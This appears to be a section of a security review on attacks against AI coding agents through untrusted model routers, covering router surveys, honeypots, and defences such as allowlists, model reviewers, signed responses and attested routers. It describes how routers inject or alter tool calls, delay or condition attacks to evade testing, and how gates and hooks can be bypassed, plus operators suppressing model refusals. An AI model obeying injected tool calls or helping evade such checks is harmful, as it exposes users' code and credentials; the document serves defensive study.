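Two defences can both reduce attack success to zero and still offer very different protection. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two ways of protecting an agent whose memory contained an attacker's instructions. One blocked risky actions unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and set fixed limits on details such as who could receive money. The other used a warning in the prompt and a keyword filter. Without protection, a third of the attacks succeeded.

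| | Gate and limits | Warning and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0 of 360 | 0 of 360 |
| Attacks in which the model proposed the risky action | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With the gate, about half of the attacks still misled the model, but the gate relied on a record that neither the model nor the attacker could write. With the warning, the model usually declined the action or proposed it without the details needed to carry it out. That result depends on how one model reacted to one set of attacks. The model also completed no legitimate tasks with the warning, so an agent that did nothing would have scored the same.

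Yin then ran both defences on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, an established benchmark, with 576 attack cases. The unprotected agent failed in 25 cases, the agent with the warning in 11 and the agent with the gate in 3. The agent completed 87.7% of users' tasks with the warning and 86.6% with no protection, so this time the warning did no visible harm to legitimate work. Neither the warning's perfect security score nor its severe effect on legitimate work recurred in the new setting, which is the study's best evidence that results based on a model's behaviour may not carry over.

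The evidence that the gate is safer is weaker. The difference between 3 and 11 failures just misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056), and many of the 576 cases share the same tasks. All three failures were password changes, which the gate's rules did not cover, and in three other parts of AgentDojo the gate brought no clear benefit. Yin classes these as outside the gate's intended scope. That is a fair warning to anyone installing such a gate, but if every failure is classed as out of scope, the claim that the gate works within its scope becomes hard to refute.

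In the banking tests, AgentDojo's checks of system state missed 11 attacks that appeared in the record of tool calls, so the failure counts above may be too low. A fixed check detects only the effects its author anticipated, so testers should occasionally compare its results with the full log.

An interception test may record no successful interceptions because the model declined to turn off the certificate check, the agent program forbade it or the sandbox blocked the connection. The tester can separate these causes by sending the agent a tool call that turns off the check directly, as SIDEL delivers altered calls, instead of waiting for the model to produce one. If the agent executes the call, the result depended on the model, and the next model update could change it.

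## Measurements of routers in real use

The replay experiments do not show how often real routers alter tool calls. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers that anyone could buy or find online. They also leaked one of their own keys and set up decoys to see whose traffic would arrive.

### How the 428 tests worked

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public online communities. They put each router through the same four steps, which *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes in detail.

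The researchers registered an account with the router, then ran a coding agent in a sandbox and sent its model traffic through the router. The agent worked on a random selection of the researchers' own tasks and tasks from TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, so its normal work included running commands, installing packages and editing files. The sandbox executed every tool call that came back, while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then reviewed the flagged runs and labelled each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

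A router may rewrite a response for a legitimate reason, such as converting it to another provider's format, so Liu and colleagues counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it changed a tool call into a command or software package under an attacker's control.

The researchers also sent canaries, which are credentials planted to detect theft, through the routers. These were access keys for Amazon's cloud service and the private key of an Ethereum wallet that held less than $50. An Amazon key counted as used if it later produced any activity on Amazon's systems, even if a thief only checked that it worked.

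| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 (3.6%; interval 0.1% to 18%) | 8 (2.0%; interval 0.9% to 3.9%) |
| Someone used a planted Amazon key | 0 (interval 0% to 12%) | 17 (4.3%; interval 2.5% to 6.7%) |
| Someone drained the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The 95% confidence intervals are calculated as if each group were a random sample of independent routers. One of the 28 paid routers injected code, so the true rate among paid routers could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly one in five. If paid routers injected code at the free routers' rate of 2%, a sample of 28 would include at least one that did so 43% of the time.

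None of the 28 paid routers stole a key, but this is equally weak evidence that they are safer. If paid routers stole keys at the same rate as free ones, a sample of 28 would still show no thefts about 30% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that paying for access makes the service more stable but does not prove that tool calls arrive unaltered.

Some free routers may have both injected code and stolen a key, so between 17 and 26 of the 400 did something hostile.

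Each test measured a path that could include several routers, because routers often buy their access from other routers. Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer who pays a Taobao reseller. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends the traffic through OpenRouter to the company hosting the model. All four can read and change the traffic, but the developer configures only the reseller.

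The 2% rate for free routers already includes any hidden routers further along the chain, so multiplying it by the number of hops would overcount them. Several of the 17 key thefts could also be the work of one thief whose router sat behind several others. In that case the observations are not independent and the intervals in the table are too narrow.

### Why black-box tests undercount

Liu and colleagues ran a black-box test, in which the tester sees a system's inputs and outputs but not how it works. Such a test can miss a router that behaves well at first.

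One of the free routers that Liu and colleagues caught tampering left the first 50 requests unaltered before it began injecting malicious calls. A tester who stopped at 50 would have recorded it as safe. Fifty intact responses in a row rule out alteration rates above about 6% only if the router treats every request alike. Waiting for 50 requests barely hinders an attacker, because a single coding task can take hundreds.

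Another free router attacked only high-autonomy sessions, and only on projects in certain programming languages. The researchers' sandbox executed everything without asking, so it presumably looked like a suitable target, but a test on a project in any other language would have missed the attack. Liu and colleagues caught these two routers because their tests happened to meet the conditions. They acknowledge that other routers may have attacked only under conditions they didn't test, so the count of nine is better read as a minimum.

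Their definition also leaves out some attacks. In the Django experiment by Luo and colleagues, the router removed a safeguard from code the model had written. That attack involved no attacker-controlled command or package, and the sandbox would have had nothing unusual to flag.

Theft is even harder to detect, because a router that copies a password changes nothing the client can see. A canary credential exposes a thief only if the thief uses it while the researchers are watching, so anyone who wanted source code or saved the keys for later would not be counted.

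### Which routers the sample represents

The sample covers the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api, dominated the free group. Both templates are popular, and Fu and colleagues report 1.25 million downloads of new-api.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) profiles "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. At least twelve of the sellers it lists named no legal entity and took payment as individuals, so buyers often have little idea who they are dealing with.

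Liu and colleagues left out company-run and invitation-only routers, and their survey of resellers provides little evidence about large services such as Amazon Bedrock or OpenRouter. Deliberate tampering is probably much rarer at these services because they have staff, contracts and reputations to lose, but they can still expose customers by accident.

*CacheProbe* (2026) found that OpenRouter leaked information about customers' prompts through shared caches. Providers cache recent prompts to save computation, with a separate cache for each organisation. By default, OpenRouter sent many customers' requests under its own shared credentials, so those customers shared a cache. A customer could therefore test whether somebody else had recently sent a particular prompt, and potentially reconstruct it piece by piece. When customers supplied their own provider keys, the tests no longer detected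 any sharing. The leak gives no control over tool calls.

Even a perfect count of malicious routers would not give a developer's risk. The earlier risk calculation used *h*, the chance that a router alters a tool call during a session. If router *i* carries a share *w*<sub>*i*</sub> of all sessions and alters a tool call in a share *a*<sub>*i*</sub> of those, then

*h* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*a*<sub>*i*</sub>.

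The survey counted routers whose *a*<sub>*i*</sub> was visibly above zero, regardless of how much traffic each one carried. If the nine routers it found together carried 0.1% of sessions, *h* would be at most 0.1%. If one of them carried a tenth of all sessions and attacked most of those sessions, *h* would be close to 10%.

### How an honest router becomes dangerous

Fu and colleagues note that the survey counts only routers that were already compromised. An honest operator can lose control of a router later. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a program that many teams use to run their own routers. The code had access to every request and response on the affected systems, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

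Accounts of the cause differ. Liu and colleagues attribute the attack to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* traces it to a stolen token for publishing LiteLLM's releases. In August, LiteLLM's developers fixed a separate flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

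Liu and colleagues ran two studies of how traffic reaches unintended recipients. In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators gather. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven Codex sessions, at least one of which contained several credentials.

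Xie and colleagues explain that a router typically keeps a pool of provider accounts and chooses one for each request. If a leaked key is added to the pool, a paying customer's session may run on a stranger's account without the customer knowing. Liu and colleagues could not always tell from the provider's logs whether a leaked key had been used this way, by a router operator directly, or by an unrelated person who had found it.

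For the second study, the researchers set up decoy routers with known weaknesses or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other operators later added the decoys to working chains of routers, and the decoys began receiving real coding sessions.

The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and 13 gigabytes of readable traffic. This traffic came from 440 Codex sessions on 398 projects or machines and contained 99 different credentials. In all 440 sessions, whoever ran the decoy could have altered shell commands on their way to the agent. Nobody was approving commands in the 401 sessions (91%) that ran in high-autonomy mode, so an attacker running the decoys would not have needed any of the hiding techniques found in the survey for those sessions.

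These measurements are the best available evidence that the conditions in the replay experiments occur in practice. Developers run agents without approvals through routers they cannot see, and the traffic contains live credentials.

### The SANS decoy

A smaller experiment produced a similar result in August 2026. Renato, a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, set up a decoy, and the center published a diary entry about it. *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) describes the decoy as a server that imitated Ollama and offered a few unremarkable models.

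After scanners discovered the server, people began requesting models that it did not offer. Ullrich infers that someone had found the server and was advertising it to customers as something better, such as the latest version of Anthropic's Opus. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) adds that the server had been listed under sought-after model names in directories of "free" services.

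OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that the decoy then received a real coding session, including its history, output from the user's file system, the names of working folders and a list of the tools the agent could use. The decoy did not trigger any of those tools.

One session is not enough to estimate a rate, but the SANS result strengthens the finding by Liu and colleagues because it comes from a different team using a different kind of decoy. It also helps that Renato apparently did nothing to attract coding agents beyond leaving a server open, whereas Liu and colleagues had advertised their leaked key in groups where router operators would see it.

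The decoys of Liu and colleagues passed requests on to real OpenAI models, so a hostile operator would have had to alter a genuine response. The SANS decoy posed as the model itself, so a hostile operator could have written the tool calls directly, and no genuine response would have existed for the developer to compare them with.

### Whose sessions reach a decoy

Most visitors to a decoy are not developers at work. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral launched in late October. Over four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, and only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. About three quarters of the requests were for inventory, such as lists of models and version numbers. One client sent the same arithmetic test 6,408 times.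 The 40,000 access attempts in the study by Liu and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how many people were involved.

Many of these visitors want free computing power. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, describes scanners that send the title question to one server after another, apparently to find open models they can use. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a group that had run out of paid credits and used an exposed server as a backup for a five-agent workflow.

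Others are attackers themselves. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs, the research arm of the same security company, caught three operators using its decoys to power offensive tools. Two sent requests from automated penetration-testing systems, one of which had instructions to attack a real French auction site. The third used Codex with instructions designed to suppress the model's refusals.

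The 440 sessions are not a random sample of coding agent sessions. They all came from Codex and reached a weakly protected server through channels that most companies would forbid. Besides developers who are less careful than most, the users may include attackers, who have good reason to run a tool without approvals.

The number of people behind the sessions is also unknown. One person who always used the same mode could account for 30 sessions across 30 projects.

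Some of these users may have been careful by their own standards. A customer who paid a reseller and received working answers could not have known that the reseller's traffic went through a decoy.

### Strangers who had not consented

For the same reason, the people in the 440 sessions had not agreed to take part in a study. Some of the code may have belonged to their employers or clients, who had not chosen the router either.

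Liu and colleagues kept only aggregate metadata and salted hashes, and they retired their own exposed credentials when the observation period ended. A salted hash is a fingerprint computed from a piece of text and a random value, which lets researchers count distinct credentials without storing them.

These safeguards limit the damage if someone later steals the research data. But the researchers' software still read strangers' traffic, since it had to find a credential before it could hash it. Keeping only hashes also makes it hard to trace the owners of 99 exposed credentials and tell them to replace the credentials.

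Perhaps the most serious objection is that Liu and colleagues collected far more data than they needed. The Codex requests that Zenity Labs captured included the agent's permission instructions as well as its conversation. A decoy could have answered the resellers' test questions, read the permission setting from the first request of each coding session and then refused to continue. This would still have shown that real sessions arrive and that many run without approvals.

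If the decoys had kept refusing requests, resellers would probably have dropped them, and the researchers would have found fewer credentials. But a precise percentage is of little use when the sample is so unrepresentative, and a few dozen sessions would have supported the finding almost as well as 440. Meanwhile, the decoys supplied about 2 billion tokens of free service to a market that the researchers consider dangerous.

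Most of these sessions would otherwise have gone through somebody else's router, possibly one run by a thief. That is a good argument that the study did its subjects little harm, but it is no substitute for their consent. The paper's case for publication, as quoted by Help Net Security, is that defenders gain more from the work than attackers do. That argument does not address the people whose sessions the researchers observed.

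Renato's experiment raises the same problem on a much smaller scale. Zenity Labs took a more aggressive approach, publishing all three operators' IP addresses and quoting from their prompts. It also used a name in the request's metadata to trace the Codex user to a GitHub account, but did not publish the name.

Zenity Labs considers the account's owner the likely operator. The chains that Liu and colleagues describe make this less certain, because a reseller's customer could appear in the metadata without knowing about the exposed server. The instructions to suppress refusals make an innocent customer less likely in this case, but a research team that treats every visitor to a decoy as an attacker will eventually expose a victim.

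### Attackers on local networks

None of these studies observed a stranger on a local network attacking a coding agent. The evidence that agents are vulnerable to such an attack comes from staged tests such as Nußer's, which do not measure how often anyone attempts one.

Field data on other attack routes shows that agents act carelessly on real machines. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who used a beacon, a signal sent when a package is installed, to trace installations to the programs that started them, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. Hertz, one of the researchers, blames agents for accepting vendors' documentation without question. This kind of attack works even over a secure connection.

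An incident reported by Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring, comes closer to the local-network case. Claude Code was running with its permission checks bypassed and downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection. Anyone on the network path could have replaced the program without causing a certificate error. Elastic does not report that anyone did, so the incident shows only that an attack was possible.

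Local attacks are also much harder to count. A decoy router on the internet can collect traffic from anywhere, but an attacker with a false access point has to be near the victim, and a researcher has to be nearby to catch the attack. A local version of Liu and colleagues' survey would mean taking sandboxed agents and planted credentials to hotels, cafés and conferences and recording every failed certificate or host-key check. Most of these failures would probably be innocent, so the researchers would then have to separate them from the attacks.

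## Tests of countermeasures

Several of the groups that studied router attacks also tested defences, because a developer can't tell from a survey of routers whether a particular one is trustworthy. A defence can check where a command connects, what it does, or who produced it. Security reminders in the prompt check none of these, and they can't stop a router from altering a command after the model has written it.

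| Defence | What it verifies | Router alters a tool call | Router copies a secret | Stranger presents a false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | The domain or package that a command names | Stops some | No protection | Helps only if the false server's name is not on the list |
| Content screening | Whether the command looks dangerous | Stops some | No protection | May flag a command that turns off the check |
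| Signed response | That the model produced the tool call | Stops it | No protection without added encryption | No protection |
| Attested router | The code that handles the traffic | Stops it | Stops it | No protection |
| Enforced certificate check | The identity of the server | No protection | No protection | Stops it |

### Allowlists

An allowlist names the domains and packages that an agent may use. Liu and colleagues built a gate that blocks shell commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. They tested it on 1,000 harmless commands and 1,000 altered ones, all generated by their own scripts. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the gate blocked every altered command and 1.0% of the harmless ones. The false alarms all involved installers from mirrors (copies of a download site) missing from the list.

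The allowlist that Fu and colleagues tested with SIDEL works on the same principle, but it stopped only 30.8% to 44.1% of malicious calls. Most of the difference comes from the attack samples. Half of Liu and colleagues' samples altered a command and half replaced a package name, which are the changes their gate was built to catch. Fu and colleagues' 400 samples also include calls that write a bug into a file or read a secret from disk. Their allowlist checks only the domains and package names in commands. Only 277 of the samples run a command, so the allowlist could have stopped at most 69% of them all.

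The 100% figure shows that a gate can reliably recognise the attacks it was designed for. The lower figures reflect how many of Fu and colleagues' samples it was not designed to catch, and the result could be very different with a real attacker's mix of attacks.

Fu and colleagues' allowlist stopped 34.9% of the calls when the router replaced the whole response, and 44.1% when it added the same calls to a genuine response. A fixed rule should treat the same call the same way in both cases, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Differences of about ten points in this experiment may therefore have little to do with how subtle the attack is.

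Attackers who know how Liu and colleagues' gate works can defeat it, and it blocked nothing in a simple test with such an attacker. Liu and colleagues still consider it the strongest defence that a developer can install today without a provider's help, though they regard it as only a coarse filter.

Luo and colleagues saw a similar drop with CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that separates the user's instructions from untrusted data. On AgentDojo, their router attack succeeded 14.5% of the time against CaMeL, but the rate rose to 50.1% after they adapted the attack to it. Tests that use only a fixed set of attacks may therefore make a defence look much better than it is. CaMeL also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed from 87.2% to 37.9%.

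A gate can also fail because of how it is installed. In Claude Code, a developer can add one as a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* cites Anthropic's documentation for two defaults that can let calls past the gate. If the hook crashes or times out, the call continues through the normal permission process, so in high-autonomy mode it runs. A mistyped file path disables the gate without warning. Before relying on a hook, a developer should test it with a harmless call that it ought to refuse.

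### Screening and model review

Liu and colleagues' second defence scores each tool call on visible features, such as risky shell patterns and how random the arguments look. It flagged 89.0% of altered commands and 6.7% of harmless calls. It caught only 50.0% of replaced package names, presumably because one package name looks much like another. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost none of the replaced packages.

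A language model can consider more context when reviewing a tool call. Fu and colleagues gave four models a summary of the task, the recent tool calls and the call awaiting execution. A first stage leaned heavily towards blocking, and a second reconsidered the blocked calls. The models connected directly to their providers, bypassing the router. The table gives the share of malicious calls that each defence stopped and, in the last column, the wrong-block ratio.

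| Defence | Response replaced | Call added | Call added, text rewritten | Response regenerated | Wrong-block ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7–43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21.1–25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 14.9–20.4% |

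All four reviewers did best when the router replaced the whole response. Genuine material around a malicious call may make a reviewer less likely to flag it, but this is uncertain because the allowlist's results also varied, for unexplained reasons. Fu and colleagues did not test any reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a stronger model might catch more attacks.

File edits did not trigger a review in these experiments, so the 49 malicious samples that edit a file went through unexamined, and no reviewer could have stopped more than 88% of all malicious samples. This is a serious gap because an edit is a natural place for a router to plant a security flaw.

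Fu and colleagues did not test the allowlist together with a reviewer. When the router replaced the response, using the allowlist with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the reviewer would have stopped between 64% and 88% of the calls, depending on how many of the same calls both would have caught.

Reviewing the edits might not be enough, because a subtle flaw looks like ordinary code. Luo and colleagues ran several automated detectors on code that their router had weakened, with the threshold set to flag 5% of unaltered code. The best was a perplexity filter, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. It caught 30% of the altered programming exercises and 9% of the altered Django fixes. A fixed set of policy rules caught none.

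### False alarms when attacks are rare

Fu and colleagues measure the cost of a defence with the wrong-block ratio:

wrong-block ratio = harmless calls denied ÷ all calls denied.

When the router replaced the response, the allowlist denied 231 harmless calls and 419 malicious ones, so 35.5% of the denied calls were harmless. This is different from the false-positive rate, which is the share of all harmless calls that were denied. The paper does not give the total number of harmless calls needed to calculate that rate. If each of the 1,200 runs had contained ten harmless calls, the false-positive rate would have been 1.9%.

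The ratio also depends on how often the tester attacks, which in this experiment was in every run. If only one run in a hundred had contained an attack, the allowlist would have denied about four malicious calls but still about 231 harmless ones, a ratio of 98%. The ratio is useful for comparing defences within the experiment, but it gives little indication of how a defence would perform in normal work.

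Attacks are probably rarer still for most developers. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is malicious, and that a gate blocks every malicious command and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 commands, the gate will correctly block one and wrongly block about 100. More generally, if a share *π* of commands is malicious, and a defence blocks a share *d* of malicious commands and a share *f* of harmless ones, then

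wrong blocks per right block = *f*(1 − *π*) ÷ (*dπ*).

At the same attack rate, Liu and colleagues' screen would raise about 750 false alarms for each attack it caught. With the stricter threshold, the figure falls to about 230, but the screen misses more than half of the attacks.

If an agent runs 300 commands a day, the gate would wrongly block about three of them daily, while the agent would encounter a real attack about once a month. By the time an attack comes, the developer may be approving blocked commands out of habit. Liu and colleagues' test did not reveal this problem because half of the commands were malicious, so the gate made about 100 correct blocks for each wrong one.

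The gate's false alarms all came from mirrors missing from the list, so adding a few would remove them. The attack rate varies widely between developers. On a direct connection to the provider, no router can alter anything. With a router that alters one command in a hundred, the gate would wrongly block about one command for each one it rightly blocked, which most people would accept.

### Logs and later detection

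Liu and colleagues' third defence is a transparency log, a record in which the client can add entries but cannot change old ones. Each entry holds the request, the response, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the response. The log does not prevent attacks, but if a router later turns out to be hostile, the developer can find out which sessions passed through it and which credentials to replace.

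*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives an average log entry size of about 1.26 kilobytes, based on synthetic data. A log that kept the full text of real coding requests would be far larger. The developer should remove secrets before saving an entry, because an attacker could also steal them from the log.

A client's log contains only what the router delivered, so it can't prove that a response was altered. Luo and colleagues tried a statistical test that compares a service's responses with the genuine model's. The test flagged 54.2% of runs in which the router had the model rewrite its responses, at a threshold that should flag only 5% of honest runs, although they describe the rewritten responses as statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. The test is too unreliable for blocking individual commands, but a flag would be a good reason to investigate a router. The rewriting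 also roughly doubles token use on the affected turns, which a developer who sees the provider's bill might notice.

### How signed responses work

As Help Net Security explains, controls on the developer's machine can inspect a command but cannot verify that it matches what the model produced. Only the provider can supply that proof. Luo and colleagues designed a signing scheme for this purpose called sign-c, modelled on DKIM, which lets a mail domain sign its messages so that recipients can detect tampering by intermediate servers.

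The scheme adds a gateway in front of the model, which holds a private signing key, and a small program called a shim beside the agent. One exchange works as follows:

1. Before any traffic flows, the shim obtains the provider's public key and a rule that every response must carry a signature. These come with the shim's installation or directly from the provider, because a dishonest router could supply false ones.
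2. The agent sends a request. The shim signs it, and the gateway checks the signature, so the router cannot change the request unnoticed.
3. The model responds. The gateway extracts the parts that determine what the agent will do, which are the tool calls in order, their arguments and the reason the model stopped. It then puts them into a standard form.
4. The gateway signs a short record, *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(*κ*(*q*)), *H*(*κ*(*c*))⟩. Here *s* is the session, *t* is the turn, *q* is the request, *c* is the set of tool calls, *κ* puts each into standard form and *H* computes a hash.
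5. The router forwards the response and its signature. The shim rebuilds the record from what it received and passes the tool calls to the agent only if the record matches and the signature is valid.

The standard form is needed because honest routers reorder fields and change spacing, which would invalidate a signature over the raw text. Including the session, turn and request in the record prevents a router from passing off an old genuine response as new. The rule from step 1 prevents it from removing the signature. A router can still block everything, but the developer will notice.

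In Luo and colleagues' tests, the shim rejected every altered response across 353 programming exercises and 58 Django fixes. It also accepted all 694 genuine AgentDojo responses. The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, or 0.0167% of a typical response time of 17.8 seconds. The same delay would be about 0.3% of a one-second response.

The zero false rejections deserve more caution. If errors occurred at random, 694 clean results would rule out only rates above about 0.4%, and a rate just below that could still interrupt most tasks that take 300 rounds. In practice, errors are more likely to come from a particular kind of reformatting that the standard form doesn't handle. Luo and colleagues tested reordered fields and changed spacing, but not responses that arrive in pieces or routers that convert one provider's format into another's. The first omission is important because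 coding agents commonly receive responses in pieces. Luo and colleagues also ran the signing gateway themselves, on the router software new-api, and no provider took part.

The signature does not cover the model's explanatory text, so a router can still alter it to mislead the developer. It also does not hide the prompts, so a router can copy any password they contain. Luo and colleagues offer an optional layer that encrypts everything except the details the router needs, such as the model's name, but this too requires the provider's cooperation. A valid signature also doesn't make a command safe. If a false set-up page leads a model to propose running an attacker's script, the provider will still sign that tool call.

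Rejecting an altered call does not recover the original. Under attack on AgentDojo, an agent with sign-c completed 80.9% of users' tasks, compared with 87.2% for an undefended agent that was not attacked.

### Whether providers sign their responses

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, rewritten in October, still treats signing as something providers have yet to ship. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks for a signature or a link that would prove OpenAI had returned a particular output. The post is weak evidence that OpenAI offered neither at the time.

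At least one small provider, EigenLabs, signs its model responses. According to its *Verify Signature*, every response from its EigenAI service carries a signature covering the model's identifier, the prompt and the output. A signature protects an agent only if something checks it before the tool call runs.

Anthropic already signs the blocks of its responses that contain the model's reasoning, but its own servers check the signatures when a client sends those blocks back. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) shows how such checks can fail without an attack. For several hours in January, customers who mixed traffic between Anthropic's own service and the versions hosted by Amazon and Google could receive invalid-signature errors. A signing scheme for tool calls would have to handle this switching too, since many developers use routers to move between services.

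Anthropic's guide for gateway operators also lists fields that a gateway should forward to the provider byte for byte. Honest operators can follow this instruction, but it gives the agent no way to detect an operator who ignores it.

### Routers in attested hardware

Signing depends on providers, but in June 2026 Xie and colleagues proposed AEGIS, a router that requires no change at the provider and prevents its own operator from reading or altering the traffic.

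AEGIS handles the traffic inside an enclave, a region of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or modify. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the program in the enclave. The operator publishes the program's source code, and the client, or a coding agent working for it, reviews the code, builds the program and records its hash. The client or its agent also checks that the same version appears in a public log, which makes it harder for the operator to show different clients different programs.

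At the start of each session, a small program on the developer's machine sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation that contains this number, a hash of the enclave's code and a fingerprint of the connection's certificate. The developer's machine sends the prompt only if all three are correct. The enclave then forwards the traffic unchanged, and only to providers on a list built into its code. Accounts and billing are handled outside the enclave, where the operator can see sizes, timing and token counts but not the text.

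Xie and colleagues tried altered commands, replaced packages, attacks that wait for a trigger, and theft of secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. The result serves more as a check that the design keeps the operator from reading or changing the text than as a detection rate. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including 2.0 from the enclave. For a 4-megabyte request, the total rose to 183 milliseconds.

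These guarantees depend on someone reviewing the code properly. The traffic-handling code is only 851 lines long, which makes a review practical. To test this, Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The result is encouraging, but a malicious operator would presumably hide a flaw more carefully than a researcher building a test.

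The study does not cover attacks on the hardware. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from the sizes and timing of a streamed response, and the router's operator is unusually well placed to do so. AEGIS does not convert between providers' formats, so developers would lose one of the conveniences of a router. The main limitation is that the operator has to adopt AEGIS. A reseller that profits from customers' secrets will not adopt it, although a careful developer could then refuse to use that reseller.

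Similar services already exist. Xie and colleagues write that clients can verify existing attested gateways only after sending a prompt, but Phala, which sells one, documents a verifier that checks the gateway first. Phala also issues signed receipts with hashes of the exact request and response. According to Phala's instructions, ordinary clients don't check the gateway or the receipts, so a developer has to install separate software to do it.

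### Protection from strangers on the network

None of these experiments tested an attacker on the network. Fu et al. and Luo et al. both exclude attacks on encrypted connections, and Nußer did not repeat the Codex attacks with safer settings. So there are no success rates to compare, but the way the Codex attacks worked shows what each protection would probably do.

Turning network access off, as Codex does by default for commands, would stop all three attacks on Codex, but it would also stop any task that needs a download. A list of permitted destinations is less disruptive, but it identifies them by name. It might therefore let the fake GitHub through, as might OpenAI's rules for its own staff, and it would not block a fake copy of a server that the developer has asked the agent to log in to.

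A sandbox limits what the attacker's code can do once it runs, but in Pye's capture Codex read a file of cloud credentials even with its default sandbox on. An attacker's program with the same access could presumably read that file too. Limiting outbound traffic as well would make the credentials harder to send away.

Enforcing the certificate check addresses the cause directly, provided that the model cannot switch the check off. A rule that searches commands for the option that disables it is easy to write but incomplete, because programs offer many ways to disable the check and a script can do so without the option appearing in the command. Sending all the agent's web traffic through a gateway on the developer's side is more reliable. The gateway opens the outside connections itself and refuses any bad certificate, so if the model turns off checking, it affects only the connection between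 the agent and the gateway. The gateway must also refuse unencrypted downloads.

SSH needs its own version of this protection. The list of known host keys would have to be stored where the agent cannot change it, and the SSH client would have to ignore any option to skip checking the server's key against that list.

A tester could compare these protections by turning them on one at a time and sending the agent the same command to skip certificate checks. The tester should also count the ordinary tasks that each protection breaks, because a developer whose agent can't reach a self-signed test server may turn the protection off.

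## Reporting the findings

A tester who finds that a coding agent skips certificate checks has to decide whom to tell first and how much to publish. Publishing the flaw immediately warns users, but it also shows attackers how to exploit it before anyone has a fix. Many security researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which they first report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it later.

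### From first report to publication

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and vendors coordinate disclosures. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases, which the centre adapted from the international standard ISO/IEC 30111:

1. **Discovery.** A researcher finds the flaw.
2. **Reporting.** The researcher sends a report to the vendor or, if necessary, to a third-party coordinator.
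3. **Validation and prioritisation.** The vendor checks the report and ranks it against others.
4. **Remediation.** The vendor develops and tests a fix, and the researcher confirms that it works.
5. **Public awareness.** The researcher, the vendor or both publish the flaw and its remedy.
6. **Deployment.** Users install the fix.

A provider can replace a coding agent's hosted model overnight, but a change to the agent program reaches most developers only when they update. One finding may therefore need two fixes that reach developers at different times.

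CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* advises everyone involved to assume that a reporter means well and to avoid surprises. For a tester, this mainly means telling the vendor early what they intend to publish and when.

OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to acknowledge a report within three business days. In its policy on CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and then agrees a publication date with them. In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic asks researchers to wait for written confirmation before telling the public or a third party. Neither company commits to a date for a fix. OpenAI's request arguably lapses if the company rejects a report, because it is no longer working on a fix. Anthropic's request has no such limit, so a researcher who follows it strictly could wait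 indefinitely.

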